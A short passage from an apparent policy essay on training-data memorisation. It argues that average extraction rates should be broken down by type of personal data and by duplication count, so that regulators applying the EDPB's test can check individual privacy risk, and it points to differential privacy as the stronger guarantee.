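An average is therefore reasonable for choosing between two ways of training a model, but it is a poor basis for a promise to a patient or a songwriter. Developers could report separate rates for each kind of personal data and for records with one copy, a few copies and many. A regulator applying the EDPB's test could then look first at the group with the highest rate. Each group's rate would still be an average, and someone with a single unusual record would have to rely on it unless the developer had also trained with differential privacy.
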